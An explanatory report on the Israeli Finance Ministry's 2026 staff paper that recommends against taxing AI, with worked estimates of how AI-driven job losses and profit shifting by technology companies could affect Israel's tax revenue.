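# The Israeli Finance Ministry's 2026 advice against taxing AI

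## What the ministry recommended, and how Israel raises its taxes

On 29 September 2026 Shmuel Abramzon, the chief economist of Israel's Finance Ministry, gave the finance minister a first set of recommendations on taxation in the age of artificial intelligence. The chief economist forecasts state revenue and advises on tax policy. His staff paper warns that AI could shrink that revenue, especially revenue from wages, but advises against any tax aimed at AI itself, whether on AI agents (software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), robots, or computing (the processing power that trains and runs AI models). If the state has to replace lost revenue, the paper favors raising taxes on things other than work.

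The minister, Bezalel Smotrich, had asked his officials some months earlier for a professional review of tax policy as AI tools spread through the labour market. Gad Lior (2026) first reported the story on the news site ynet, in *האוצר נגד מס על בינה מלאכותית* ("The Treasury against a tax on artificial intelligence"), on the day Smotrich received the paper. By Lior's account, Abramzon led the work and consulted people inside and outside government.

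In July the ministry had invited the public to send in proposals on the same subject. That month Asaf Zagrizak (2026), in *מתחת לרדאר* ("Under the radar"), reported in the business daily Globes that the ministry was preparing for a dramatic fall in tax revenue amid layoffs and job cuts in technology companies. Zagrizak's *תוכנית האוצר* (2026) ("The Treasury's plan"), published in Globes on 6 October, gave a fuller account of the ministry's paper. The Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il summarised that account the same morning in *Минфин Израиля подготовил налоговый план для смягчения последствий ИИ-революции* (2026).

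In *מהפכת ה-AI ומערכת המס* ("The AI revolution and the tax system"), the lawyer Nimrod Sapir (2026) wrote in early November that the chief economist had recently published the analysis. No copy has been found, however, so this account of the analysis relies on press reports. They agree on the main recommendations but differ in emphasis. The ynet headline featured the refusal to tax AI, while the Globes headline featured property tax and luxury goods.

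### The recommendations

| Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| No dedicated AI tax | No special tax on AI agents, robots or computing |
| More tax certainty | Clearer rules for activity based on AI |
| Company taxes no higher than is usual abroad | The global minimum tax as the point of reference |
| Keep companies and profits in Israel | Better terms for registering companies in Israel, and safeguards against shifting income abroad |
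| Prefer taxes that do not fall on work | Vacant land, consumption, and incentives for companies to pay out undistributed profits |

On the first of these, according to Lior, the paper concludes that a dedicated tax would do much more damage than good, because it could hurt the industries that drive economic growth, slow technological development and discourage Israeli AI companies from starting up or expanding. How the damage compares with the benefit depends a good deal on what exactly the state would tax.

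The staff paper's call for certainty about how AI-based activity will be taxed continues earlier work. In February 2025 the Tax Authority published a draft procedure to give multinational technology companies a single, clear tax framework in Israel. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Joint Announcement by the Ministry of Finance* (2025) lists the chief economist's division among the bodies that developed the procedure.

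NEWSru.co.il reports that the ministry does not want to tax companies in general above the level that has become normal under the global minimum tax agreement, which sets a floor of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. A separate team is working on how to encourage firms to register themselves and their intellectual property in Israel. The paper also recommends a convenient business environment, good infrastructure and a well-trained workforce, rather than relying on tax rates alone.

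The last row of the table shows where new revenue would come from. NEWSru.co.il lists a property tax on undeveloped land, higher taxes on luxury goods, and proper collection of VAT (value-added tax, a tax on consumption) on digital services sold by foreign firms to Israeli households, which the press calls the "Netflix tax". The ministry also wants to keep pressing companies to distribute undistributed profits, on which owners pay no dividend tax while the money stays in the company. It also proposes considering charges on scarce resources that the industry needs, namely land for data centres and energy.

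That last idea is close to the tax on computing that the same paper rejects, since computing is largely buildings full of chips that use electricity. The difference seems to be that the charge would fall on a scarce local resource and not on the technology, though this may matter little to a company deciding where to put a data centre.

In the press coverage, Zagrizak describes a shift towards taxes on capital, luxury goods and vacant land. Since the ministry wants company tax no higher than elsewhere, "capital" must chiefly mean land, which cannot leave the country, and profits that owners have so far left inside their companies.

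Abramzon had argued for part of this two weeks before the paper appeared, in a Globes interview, Zagrizak's *הכלכלן הראשי קורא לקצץ בהטבות מס* (2026) ("The chief economist calls for cuts in tax benefits"). He warned that Israelis' high rate of saving gives households stability but could also hold back growth. He wanted to trim tax benefits and expected the state to collect more from consumption as a result.

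### Three threats to revenue

The recommendations address three threats that the paper identifies. Employers may cut jobs, hold wages down or replace local staff with digital services from abroad, all of which would shrink the pay that Israel can tax. Technology companies may move profits now credited to research and development in Israel to their home countries, or to places with more advanced AI infrastructure, chiefly the United States. Israel may also fail to stay competitive and keep productivity growing, both of which the paper describes as even more critical in the age of AI.

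Lost competitiveness is the vaguest of these, but it explains much of the rest of the paper. A state that collects less from wages would naturally look to tax the companies that gain from AI, but it will hesitate if it fears losing them. That leaves taxes on land, spending and retained profits.

According to NEWSru.co.il's summary, the ministry notes that past technological revolutions raised productivity without causing mass unemployment, but it considers the effects of AI deeply uncertain. In its optimistic scenario, productivity rises with little disruption to the labour market, while in the pessimistic one unemployment becomes structural and capital gathers in few hands. The ministry worries most about the period between the loss of old jobs and the creation of new ones, when unemployment could rise even if the economy later settles into a healthy balance.

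It is also unclear how productive the technology will be. Machines that replace people might make the whole economy richer, or they might be what the summary calls "mediocre technologies", good enough to displace a worker but not productive enough to bring much growth. The state would lose some tax on wages either way, but the more productive machines would also give it a larger economy to tax.

Most respondents to the July call for proposals also expected inequality to widen, with the gains going to workers who are already highly skilled and well paid. The paper describes a similar risk between countries. The corporations that control the intellectual property and other scarce AI resources are mostly American and Chinese, and a small country such as Israel will have to work out how much of the business it can win.

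The authors are more definite about the short and medium term, when they expect the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, to fall. Because Israel taxes labour more heavily than capital, tax revenue would fall even if national income did not.

This threat to wages is a forecast, and the Israeli labour market showed little sign of it in 2025. Bank of Israel's *The Economy and Economic Policy in 2025* describes exceptionally low unemployment, many vacancies and rapidly rising wages in the business sector. The war largely caused these conditions, since many workers were on reserve duty and Palestinian labourers were absent. Such a shortage could easily hide an early effect of AI, so the figures do not refute the ministry. Sapir points out that AI affects state revenue only indirectly, through its effects on jobs and businesses, but he thinks the ministry is right to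 start looking at the issue now.

### Preliminary advice to a departing minister

The paper is not binding. It contains preliminary findings from civil servants, which neither the government nor the Knesset, Israel's parliament, has adopted. Smotrich received it four weeks before a general election, and NEWSru.co.il expected the findings to go to the next government.

Scheer (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government*, that the election of 27 October cost Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu his majority without giving his main rivals an obvious path to power. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, former general Gadi Eisenkot's bloc won 48, and two Arab-led lists won 19. The president asked Eisenkot to form a government on 8 November, and on 6 December, less than three hours before his deadline, Eisenkot announced that he had done so.

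He still has to win a vote of confidence, which the Knesset must hold by 14 December. i24NEWS's *How can a 47-seat coalition win in a 120-seat Knesset?* (2026) explains how he could do so. The government needs more votes in favour than against, and abstentions count for neither side. Eisenkot's bloc has shrunk to 47 seats because the former prime minister Naftali Bennett broke with it. One of the Arab-led lists, Ra'am, should add eight votes, and the other will probably abstain. The result could be as close as 55 to 54. A deal with United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party, would lift the total to 62, but the two sides were still negotiating over military conscription.

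By 8 December the partners were aiming to take office on Thursday the 10th, according to Walla's *אלה השרים המסתמנים בממשלת איזנקוט* ("The ministers taking shape in Eisenkot's government"). Netanyahu stays in office until a new government wins the vote. If Eisenkot loses, Israel may face another election, and any action on the AI advice would be delayed further.

The paper will most likely pass to Liran Avisar Ben-Horin, whom i24NEWS's *Liran Avisar Ben-Horin poised to become Israel’s first female finance minister* (2026) named as the expected choice. She will also receive other plans. As early as June, The Jerusalem Post reported that Abramzon and the budget commissioner, Maharan Frozenfar, had told the Tax Authority to prepare a revenue plan for the next government, because economic growth could not cover the rise in spending. The Bank of Israel was recommending tax increases at that point,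 but the ministry was not. The staff paper goes a little further, though it favours higher taxes only as a response to possible erosion of the tax base, the total of income, spending or property to which a tax applies.

On 8 December, a committee of three bodies, including Abramzon's office, published a larger plan. It proposed abolishing exemptions from income tax and VAT worth 30 billion shekels and using the money to lower tax rates on employment income, mainly for higher earners. Globes' *Finance Ministry, Tax Authority unveil sweeping tax reform* (2026) calls it the biggest such reform since 2012 and says the rates will be cut only if the growing defence budget leaves room. Like the AI paper, the plan would shift some of the tax burden from work to consumption and collect VAT on digital services from abroad. Parts of the September advice may therefore reach the new minister as ordinary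 tax reform, regardless of her views on AI.

### How Israel raises its taxes

The ministry handles about $160 billion in tax revenue a year, according to *How Israel’s Ministry of Finance transformed tax revenue forecasting with AI*, by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which built the forecasting software with the ministry. Taxes on work and VAT are the largest sources, and company tax brings in less than either.

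VAT is 18%. Businesses add it to their prices and reclaim what they have paid on their own purchases, so the final consumer bears the tax. A shop that buys a chair for NIS 100 pays its supplier NIS 18 in VAT. If it sells the chair for NIS 150, it charges the customer NIS 27 in VAT, keeps NIS 18 to cover what it paid and sends the remaining NIS 9 to the state. Fruit and vegetables, shopping in the resort city of Eilat, online orders of up to $75 and digital services from foreign providers are currently exempt. VAT depends on what people spend, not how they earned it, which makes it attractive to officials who are unsure about the future of wages. Job losses would still reduce VAT revenue, because people who lose their jobs spend less.

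Israel taxes company profits in two stages. The main company tax rate was cut to 23% in 2018, so a company that makes NIS 100 in profit keeps NIS 77 after tax. Its owners pay a further tax when they take that money out as dividends, which gives them a reason to leave it in the company. Since 2025, a reform aimed at these "trapped profits" has charged closely held companies, those with only a few owners, 2% a year on excess undistributed profits. It also taxes some owners directly on profits they leave in the company. Under the staff paper's recommendations, the pressure to distribute profits would continue, although The Jerusalem Post reported in June that the reform was due for reassessment and had in effect halted investment.

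Labour taxes include income tax on wages, national insurance and health contributions. In 2025, income tax rates on wages ranged from 10% to 47%, with a 3% surtax on the highest incomes. Some income from property is taxed much more lightly. According to The Jerusalem Post, residential rent is taxed at 10%, and only on the part above an exemption of NIS 5,654. The paper's statement that Israel taxes labour more heavily than capital is based on comparisons like this.

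Many workers, however, pay no income tax. The system gives each taxpayer a number of credit points, more for parents and certain other groups, and subtracts their value from the tax due. With credits worth NIS 600 a month, someone who owes NIS 1,000 pays NIS 400, and someone who owes NIS 500 pays nothing. Only 52% of workers earn enough to owe tax after credits, as Globes reports from the committee's findings. The rest are not all low earners. Daphna Aviram-Nitzan of the Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, asked in *האם פרוגרסיביות מערכת המס בישראל הלכה רחוק מדי?* (2025) whether progressive taxation had gone too far. She pointed to people who earn around the average wage, then NIS 13,417 a month, or well above it, and still pay almost no income tax.

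This generosity leaves Israel with a narrow tax base. The committee found that the top fifth of earners bear an unusually large share of the tax on income from work by international standards. It also found that direct taxes, those on income, had grown sharply relative to indirect taxes such as VAT, so Israel has come to depend more on a fairly small number of well-paid people.

Many of those people work in technology. High-tech employees pay over 30% of income tax, according to a February 2025 figure from the Israel Innovation Authority. The industry produces about 20% of GDP and more than half of exports. Around 500 multinational companies employ some 90,000 people in Israel, which taxes their salaries in full wherever the parent company books its profits.

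That concentration shapes the ministry's worry about AI. The engineers and programmers whose tasks AI agents are taking over pay a far larger share of Israel's income tax than their share of the workforce, so losing some of their jobs would damage the budget more than it would in a country where income tax came evenly from all kinds of work. The 30% figure understates the state's exposure because it leaves out the company tax their employers pay and the VAT on what they spend.

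## Estimating how much tax revenue job losses could cost

The ministry expects AI to erode the taxes Israel collects on work, but there is no known official estimate of the loss in shekels. Such an estimate would be hard to produce because, when AI replaces a well-paid programmer, the state may lose all the tax on that salary or may even collect more than before, depending on what the programmer does next and where the employer's savings go.

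### How lower pay becomes lower revenue

According to Lior, the first threat in the staff paper covers three things employers might do. The simplest is cutting jobs. When an employer cuts a job, the employee stops paying income tax, national insurance and health contributions on the salary, and the employer stops paying its own contributions. The employer's profit rises by the amount it saves, so the state gets part of the money back through company tax.

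Freezing wages has a similar effect, but more slowly and without showing up in the unemployment figures. Income tax is progressive, so the state takes a larger share of a pay rise than of the salary as a whole. If a programmer in the 35% tax bracket misses a rise of NIS 1,000 a month, the state loses NIS 350 in income tax, plus contributions. If the employer keeps the money as profit, the state recovers NIS 230 through the 23% company tax.

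Third, a company may replace local staff with digital services from abroad. A firm that replaces a bookkeeper with an American AI subscription deducts the subscription from its taxable profit, just as it used to deduct the salary. The bookkeeper paid Israeli tax on the salary, but the American provider will normally pay its tax elsewhere. VAT does not replace the lost revenue, because a business can reclaim it.

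All three responses move income from workers to the owners of companies. Even if all the money stays in Israel, the state loses revenue when it taxes work more heavily than capital. In a made-up economy with an income of NIS 1,000 billion, workers receive 600 billion and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners receive 400 billion and pay 20%, so the state collects 260 billion. If 50 billion then moves from wages to profits, the state collects 165 billion from workers and 90 billion from owners, or 255 billion in all. Revenue falls by 5 billion even though national income is unchanged. The economy would have to grow by about 2% to make up the loss.

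How well this describes Israel depends on what owners do with their profits. If a company distributes its after-tax profit to Israeli shareholders who owe 25% on dividends, the state collects roughly 42% of the original profit, about the same share as it collects from a well-paid employee's salary. It collects less when the company keeps the profit or the shareholders are exempt. The ministry's premise is therefore strongest for the undistributed profits that it wants companies to pay out.

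### What happens to the workers

The ministry's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios differ mainly in how easily people find new work. In the optimistic scenario, wages remain a large and growing tax base. In the pessimistic one, the state permanently loses the tax on many people's wages and has to seek revenue from the few who own the capital.

Economic models can produce either result. Korinek and Suh (2024) built one such model, summarised in *The Expected Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Wage Gaps in Israel*, a 2026 study by Debowy, Epstein and Weiss for the Taub Center, a social policy institute in Jerusalem. In the model, human wages keep rising in the long run as long as there are enough tasks that AI cannot do. Once machines can do enough tasks, about 83% in the numerical version, wages eventually collapse. Before that point, wages rise while the economy accumulates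 capital fast enough to keep up with automation, and fall when it does not.

The ministry worries most about the time between the loss of old jobs and the arrival of new ones. This gap can be expensive for the state even if the optimists are right about the long run. The state loses the tax on a salary in the month it ends, but the replacement job may be years away and may need different skills. In the meantime, the state also pays more in benefits.

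Debowy and colleagues cite research on the United States between 1980 and 2016 which found that the replacement of workers by automation explained more than 40% of the change in wage gaps, while new tasks explained about 20%. These figures concern differences in pay, not the number of jobs, but they suggest that new kinds of work did not fully offset the effects of automation.

Economists often call the "mediocre technologies" in the ministry's analysis "so-so technologies". One example is a chatbot that answers customers no better than a call centre and only slightly more cheaply. The company has a reason to use it, but the saving is small compared with the lost wages, so there is little extra profit to tax and little extra income to spend on hiring people elsewhere.

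### A formula for one job

The yearly cost to the state of replacing one employee is roughly:

Net loss = L − (c × S) − N

L is the labour tax the state used to collect on the old job, and c is the company tax rate. S is the part of the employer's savings, net of the AI's cost, that remains taxable profit in Israel. N is the labour tax on whatever the worker earns next. A negative result means the state gains revenue.

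In a hypothetical example, a programmer at an Israeli-owned company earns NIS 35,000 a month, or NIS 420,000 a year. Income tax, national insurance and health contributions, including the employer's share, come to an assumed 40% of the salary, or NIS 168,000. Pension and other costs bring the employer's total bill to NIS 500,000. The company replaces the programmer with a foreign provider's AI service that costs NIS 100,000 a year, saving NIS 400,000. If it keeps the savings as profit, it pays NIS 92,000 in company tax at 23%.

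If the programmer finds a job at 20% lower pay, the new salary is NIS 336,000. Because the tax system is progressive, this estimate uses a slightly lower labour tax rate of 37%, which gives about NIS 124,000 in tax. Both labour tax rates are rounded assumptions.

| Case | Labour tax lost (NIS) | Company tax gained (NIS) | Tax on next job (NIS) | Result for the state (NIS a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
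| Quick re-employment at lower pay | 168,000 | 92,000 | 124,000 | Gain of 48,000 |
| Long unemployment | 168,000 | 92,000 | 0 | Loss of 76,000 |
| Savings passed on to foreign customers, worker re-employed at lower pay | 168,000 | 0 | 124,000 | Loss of 44,000 |

The state gains in the first case because the economy now has both the programmer's new work and the money the old employer saves. With these numbers, the state still breaks even in the first year if the programmer is out of work for a little under five months.

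The third case matters for Israel because its technology companies sell so much abroad. If their competitors also use AI, the Israeli companies may have to cut prices, and the savings then go to, for example, an American customer. An Israeli customer would instead spend the money in Israel or report higher profits there. If the company passes the savings to the American customer and the programmer also stays unemployed, the state loses the full NIS 168,000.

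The results depend heavily on how much the AI saves the employer. Suppose the AI is a so-so technology, and the service costs NIS 400,000 instead of 100,000. The employer still saves NIS 100,000 and may well replace the programmer, but the company tax on that saving is only NIS 23,000. The state loses NIS 21,000 a year even if the programmer quickly finds the lower-paid job, and NIS 145,000 if not.

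Israel taxes qualifying technology income at reduced rates. At 12%, the company tax on the original saving falls from NIS 92,000 to NIS 48,000, which eliminates nearly all of the gain from quick re-employment and raises the loss from long unemployment to NIS 120,000. But if a company taxed at the full rate distributes the remaining NIS 308,000 of its savings to shareholders who owe 25%, the state collects another NIS 77,000, enough to cover the whole loss from long unemployment at that rate.

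The formula leaves out VAT and unemployment benefits. If a household cuts its spending by NIS 118,000, VAT included, the state loses NIS 18,000 in VAT. The formula also assumes that the programmer's next job adds to total employment. If the programmer takes a job that someone else would have filled, that person may end up unemployed instead.

Multiplying the figures for one programmer by 10,000 illustrates the possible scale. The state would gain NIS 480 million a year if the programmers quickly found new jobs, and lose NIS 760 million if they were unemployed for a long time. If foreign customers received the savings, it would lose NIS 440 million, or NIS 1.68 billion if none of the programmers found work. The NIS 480 million gain is the least reliable of these figures, because 10,000 programmers looking for work at once will find it harder to get good offers than one looking alone.

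Even NIS 1.68 billion is only about 0.3% of the tax that Israel expects to collect in 2026. Revenue would fall by 1% if around 75,000 programmers stayed unemployed, at a cost of NIS 76,000 each. Zagrizak said in July that the ministry was preparing for a "dramatic" fall in revenue, which would therefore require very large job losses, a broad squeeze on pay, or a loss of company profits at the same time.

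### How many jobs AI could affect

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Israel's Labor Market*, written for the International Monetary Fund by Ece Ozge Emeksiz (2026), estimates how exposed Israeli workers are to AI. The study used Israel's 2023 labour force survey and scored 36 groups of occupations on two measures. Exposure is how closely a job's tasks match what AI can do. Complementarity is how far the job's social, ethical and physical features make AI more likely to help the worker than to replace them. Teachers and doctors score high on both.

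| Share of workers | Israel | United Kingdom | Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | 44.1% | 39.6% | 39.4% |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 23.1% | 28.1% | 24.5% |
| Low exposure | 32.8% | 32.2% | 36.1% |

About two-thirds of Israeli workers are highly exposed to AI, but most of them are in jobs where it is more likely to help. The 23.1% in the middle row face the greatest risk of displacement. They make up 31% of private-sector employment but only 8% of public-sector employment, where teaching and health care dominate.

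Workers in this group pay very different amounts of tax. The group includes professionals in information technology, business and administration, but also sales workers, many of whom earn too little to owe income tax. According to Globes' *Tax brackets reform to benefit higher earners*, the Finance Ministry has said that three tenths of earners pay 95% of income tax. Two countries with the same share of exposed workers could therefore lose very different amounts of revenue. Israel's risk is relatively high because Emeksiz expects the most affected sectors to be information technology, finance and insurance, which together account for about 12% of employment.

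Education offers less protection than in earlier waves of automation. Nearly 90% of highly educated Israelis work in exposed occupations, and about a quarter may face pressure from displacement. Emeksiz also finds younger workers more vulnerable than older ones.

These estimates describe what AI could do, not what employers have done with it. The exposure measure builds on a 2021 mapping of AI's abilities to workplace tasks, which predates the current generation of AI agents, so it may understate the risk to some jobs. It could also overstate the speed of change, because many employers have barely started using AI. In a 2025 survey by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, which Emeksiz cites, 28% of firms reported using AI. The figure was 83% in information and communications and 12% in accommodation and food.

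In September 2025 Yali Rothenberg, then the accountant general, predicted that technology would replace about 20,000 of the 60,000 people who work in government ministries, according to Globes' *Accountant General* (2025). That is a much larger share than the public-sector average suggests, but it does not contradict the IMF's forecast, because most public employees do not work in ministries. These job cuts would also affect the budget differently, because the state would save more in salaries than it would lose in tax on them.

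### What AI could do to pay

Debowy and colleagues also estimate AI's effect on wages over ten years. They apply a method developed by the economist Daron Acemoglu to Israeli household surveys covering about 48,600 workers between 2018 and 2022. They count an occupation as exposed if generative AI can do, or could soon do, at least half of its typical tasks. Workers in these occupations earn about 24% of all wages in Israel, compared with 20% in the United States.

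The study then assumes that employers will find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of that exposed work within a decade, which reduces the affected share of the economy to about 5.5%. It also assumes that AI cuts production costs by 17% where employers use it. Multiplying 5.5% by 17% gives a rise of about 0.9% in total productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Higher productivity also encourages investment, which raises the final effect on average pay to 1.55%.

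That is very little for a whole decade, given that real wages in Israel rose by an average of 2.7% a year between 2014 and 2024. It would also be slightly less than the 2% growth that the made-up economy above needed to recover from a five-point fall in the labour share.

Average pay would fall for groups that make up 29–30% of the workforce. Debowy and colleagues expect the pay gap between men and women to widen by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the gap between Jews and Arabs to narrow by 1 to 2.5 points. People with postgraduate degrees and people who did not finish school would gain, while those with only a first degree would lose.

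The predicted fall in pay for people with a first degree would reduce tax revenue, because many of them earn enough to pay a good deal of income tax. The predicted rise in pay for people with postgraduate degrees would increase revenue, since the state would take a large share of the extra pay. The study does not calculate the net effect, which could be close to zero or even positive.

In its model, displaced workers compete for other jobs, and each group bears only about 45% of the direct effect on its pay. Other groups absorb the rest through lower wages. A programmer who finds a new job quickly may therefore still reduce the tax the state collects from other people.

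The 23% adoption figure is the weakest part of the forecast because it comes from research on computer vision, a much narrower technology than the AI agents the ministry has in mind. The forecast also leaves out new tasks and the ways AI can help people do their existing jobs better. The paper describes its numbers as rough and more useful for showing the direction of change than the size.

### What has happened to jobs so far

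There is much less evidence of actual job losses. In July 2026 a weekly round-up on ynet said that AI was hurting mainly experienced high-tech workers, not only juniors. If so, each lost job would cost the state more tax revenue than the usual picture of struggling graduates implies, because experienced workers earn more. But no reliable count of Israeli jobs lost to AI has been found, and companies may have several reasons for the layoffs they announce.

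AI has also raised some people's taxable pay. The OECD economist Boris Cournède reports in *Reaping the benefits of AI* that wages for scientific research and development staff, on whom AI companies rely heavily, rose by 11% over the first seven months of 2024. Pay elsewhere in high-tech went up by 7.3%, and pay outside the industry by 4.6%. These figures are more than two years old and may reflect an early stage, when companies were hiring people to build AI and had not yet begun to replace people with it.

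The wartime labour shortage makes the recent figures harder to interpret. Interest rates also affect hiring, because technology companies depend on investors' money. By July 2026 the Bank of Israel had cut its rate twice in a row, which should encourage hiring, although companies react with a delay and many raise money in the United States.

The exchange rate may be the most important alternative to AI as an explanation for high-tech layoffs. The dollar amounts in Xinhua's *Israel's budget deficit falls to 3.2 pct* (2026) imply a rate of about 3.0 shekels to the dollar in September 2026, while Cournède used about 3.7. A salary of NIS 420,000 costs a company with dollar income about $113,000 at the older rate and about $139,000 at the newer one. This 23% increase, without any pay rise, gives companies a strong reason to move work abroad whether or not AI can do it.

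Better data could partly separate the effects of AI from those of a strong shekel. A strong shekel should affect most kinds of staff at companies that export, including staff whose work AI cannot do. AI should affect the occupations exposed to it, both at exporters and at companies that sell only in Israel. Monthly payroll records by occupation and industry would show which pattern fits better, and the Tax Authority could then tell the ministry how much revenue those job losses had cost.

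### Tax receipts in 2026

Total tax revenue shows no sign of falling. Israel collected NIS 443.7 billion in taxes from January to September 2026, according to Finance Ministry figures reported by NEWSru.co.il. That was NIS 52 billion, or 13.3%, more than in the same period of 2025. After adjusting for prices, changes in tax law and one-off payments, the ministry put the increase at 8.8%.

The increase continued in October. According to Globes' *Israel's fiscal deficit widens* (2026), tax revenue over the first ten months was 8% higher in real terms than a year before. Direct taxes rose by 11% and indirect taxes by 4%, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were already reducing income tax revenue.

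But direct taxes include much more than tax on wages. Over the first nine months, receipts from companies rose by 7%, those from the self-employed by 15%, and those from tax on securities by about 53%. Strong stock markets could therefore hide weakness in high-tech salaries. If 10,000 programmers became long-term unemployed, the estimated loss of NIS 760 million would be almost invisible beside an increase of NIS 52 billion.

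The year has also gone better than the ministry forecast. Officials told the Knesset Finance Committee on 17 November that they expected about NIS 567.4 billion in tax revenue for 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israel’s Tax Burden Hits Highest Level In At Least Two Decades* (2026). They had raised their forecasts for revenue and growth, and now expected a deficit below 4% of GDP, under the 4.9% ceiling. The new revenue forecast looks cautious, because the state collected NIS 44 billion in October and needs only about NIS 40 billion a month in November and December to reach it.

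AI-related job losses might still have reduced revenue, with the effect hidden by several other things that pushed receipts up. Gad Lior, the journalist who broke the story about the staff paper, told Xinhua that the deficit shrank mainly because of the recovery after the war with Iran, fought from late February to early April. Consumers spent more and paid more tax. Government spending also grew slowly, partly because Israel had no new budget for the first three months of the year, so the deficit alone makes revenue look stronger than it was.

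Officials told the committee that a significant share of the revenue also came from deliberate tax increases. Taxes now amount to 25.5% of GDP, the highest level in at least twenty years. The Jerusalem Post reported that since 2025 the state has also stopped adjusting tax credit points for inflation. An employee whose pay only keeps up with prices therefore pays more tax in real terms. Liran Avisar Ben-Horin, who chaired the session and is now the expected finance minister, complained that these measures weighed heavily on working Israelis. Her criticism could make it harder for her to raise taxes again to replace lost labour taxes.

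AI has contributed to the rise in tax revenue. Globes' *Israel's fiscal deficit narrows, thanks to Nvidia* (2026) attributes part of it to exports by Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, which has large operations in Israel. Zagrizak reported in October that the investment house Leader Capital Markets expected a deficit of 4% for the year because of an exceptional rise in tax receipts linked to those exports. Market analysts saw this as temporary relief that would not, on its own, keep the government's debt from becoming more expensive. The extra revenue also makes the budget more dependent on the profit one foreign company reports in Israel.

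## Keeping technology profits taxable in Israel

The tax Israel collects from Nvidia, and from every other multinational with a research centre in the country, depends on how much of its worldwide profit the company reports there. The second threat described in the staff paper is that these companies will report less. They might deliberately shift profit abroad. According to NEWSru.co.il, the profit credited to a research centre also falls automatically if AI lets the centre manage with fewer people, even if the company moves nothing abroad.

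The third threat is that Israeli companies lose competitiveness and never earn the profits at all. High-tech has produced about a third of Israel's economic growth since 2017, according to Globes' *Tax Authority targets tech employee stock options* (2026), so a weaker industry would reduce wages, profits and spending. In April 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority warned in a draft strategy that Israeli high-tech could lose its standing without a plan suited to AI. Israel ranked ninth of 83 countries in the 2024 Tortoise index of national AI strength, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, with private investment among its strengths and infrastructure among its weaknesses. Weak infrastructure also makes it easier for companies to move profits abroad, because a company whose research runs on American computers can argue that the results belong partly to the United States.

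### How Israel taxes a research centre

A multinational's research centre usually works only for its parent company, which sells the finished products around the world, so the group has to set a price for the research. Tax authorities generally expect that price to match what unrelated companies would agree on. Under the cost-plus method, which is common, the parent covers the centre's costs and adds a fixed percentage. This markup is the centre's taxable profit, however well the products sell.

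Suppose a centre spends NIS 100 million a year and the markup is 10%. The parent pays it NIS 110 million, leaving a taxable profit of NIS 10 million. Company tax at 23% comes to NIS 2.3 million. If AI cuts the costs to NIS 70 million, the profit falls to NIS 7 million and the tax to NIS 1.61 million. The state loses NIS 690,000 a year, although the centre may be doing as much research as before.

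It loses far more in labour taxes. If the whole saving comes from cutting staff, and each person costs the NIS 500,000 a year assumed earlier for a programmer, the centre has cut 60 jobs. At NIS 168,000 per job, the lost labour tax is about NIS 10.1 million, almost 15 times the loss in company tax.

The centre might also buy the AI services itself, in which case they would count among its costs. The table compares the possibilities in millions of shekels a year, assuming that none of the 60 people finds new work.

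| Case | Centre's costs | Taxable profit | Company tax at 23% | Company and labour tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Parent buys the AI | 70 | 7 | 1.61 | 10.8 |
| Centre buys the AI for 6 million | 76 | 7.6 | 1.75 | 10.6 |
| Centre buys the AI for 30 million | 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 10.1 |

The state collects about the same tax whether the centre or its parent buys the AI. If the centre replaces NIS 30 million of salaries with NIS 30 million of software bills, its company tax stays the same, but the state still loses the labour tax on those salaries. The parent might also argue that the centre merely passes the software bill on and should earn no markup on it, in which case the taxable profit would be NIS 7 million whoever bought the software.

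The cost-plus method also changes the earlier estimate of what a lost job costs the state. When an Israeli-owned company replaces 60 programmers who quickly find lower-paid work, the state gains about NIS 2.9 million a year. If a cost-plus centre replaces them with AI bought by its foreign parent, the parent keeps the savings and the state loses about NIS 3.3 million.

This assumes the parent wants the same research for less money. If AI makes Israeli engineers more productive, the parent may order more research from them instead. If a centre's costs grew to NIS 130 million, its taxable profit would be NIS 13 million, and it would probably have more staff paying income tax.

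Ordinary research centres bring the state more tax through their staff than through their profits. Multinationals employ roughly 90,000 people in Israel. If each of them cost and earned as much as the hypothetical programmer, and all worked in cost-plus centres with no other expenses, they would generate about NIS 15 billion a year in labour tax and about NIS 1 billion in company tax. The true figures will differ, but labour tax would probably still be larger.

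### Who owns the intellectual property

The balance changes when an Israeli company owns the intellectual property, such as patents, software and chip designs. The owner keeps the profit left after paying everyone else involved, including researchers who work for a fixed fee.

The ministry's talk of "registering" intellectual property in Israel can be misleading. A company registers a patent separately in each country where it wants protection, and an Israeli company can own American patents. Tax depends on which company in the group owns the patent and where that company is resident. Tax authorities also look at who did the research, made the decisions and took the risks, so a group cannot simply assign its profits to an office with no staff.

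Suppose the centre in the example develops a product whose technology earns NIS 500 million a year. If the foreign parent owns the technology, Israel taxes only the NIS 10 million markup, at the full rate, and collects NIS 2.3 million. If the Israeli company owns it and pays a reduced rate of 6% on the NIS 500 million, Israel collects NIS 30 million, about thirteen times as much.

Nvidia is the most prominent real example. It bought the Israeli company Mellanox for $6.9 billion in 2020, and The Jerusalem Post's *Following Nvidia's bonanza* explains that the intellectual property stayed in Israel after the sale. Israel therefore taxes part of the profit from chips Nvidia sells worldwide. NEWSru.co.il reports an estimate by Jonathan Katz, chief economist of Leader Capital Markets, that at a rate of about 6%, Nvidia's tax could reach NIS 11 billion for 2026 even on conservative assumptions.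 For 2027 he expects NIS 15 billion on those assumptions but considers NIS 20 billion more likely. The 2026 estimate equals the labour tax on about 65,000 of the hypothetical programmers.

Little of this growth comes from activity in Israel. The economy grew at an annual rate of 8% in the third quarter of 2026 with Nvidia included, and 4% without it. If Nvidia moved the intellectual property abroad, much of the revenue could leave too, even if every engineer stayed.

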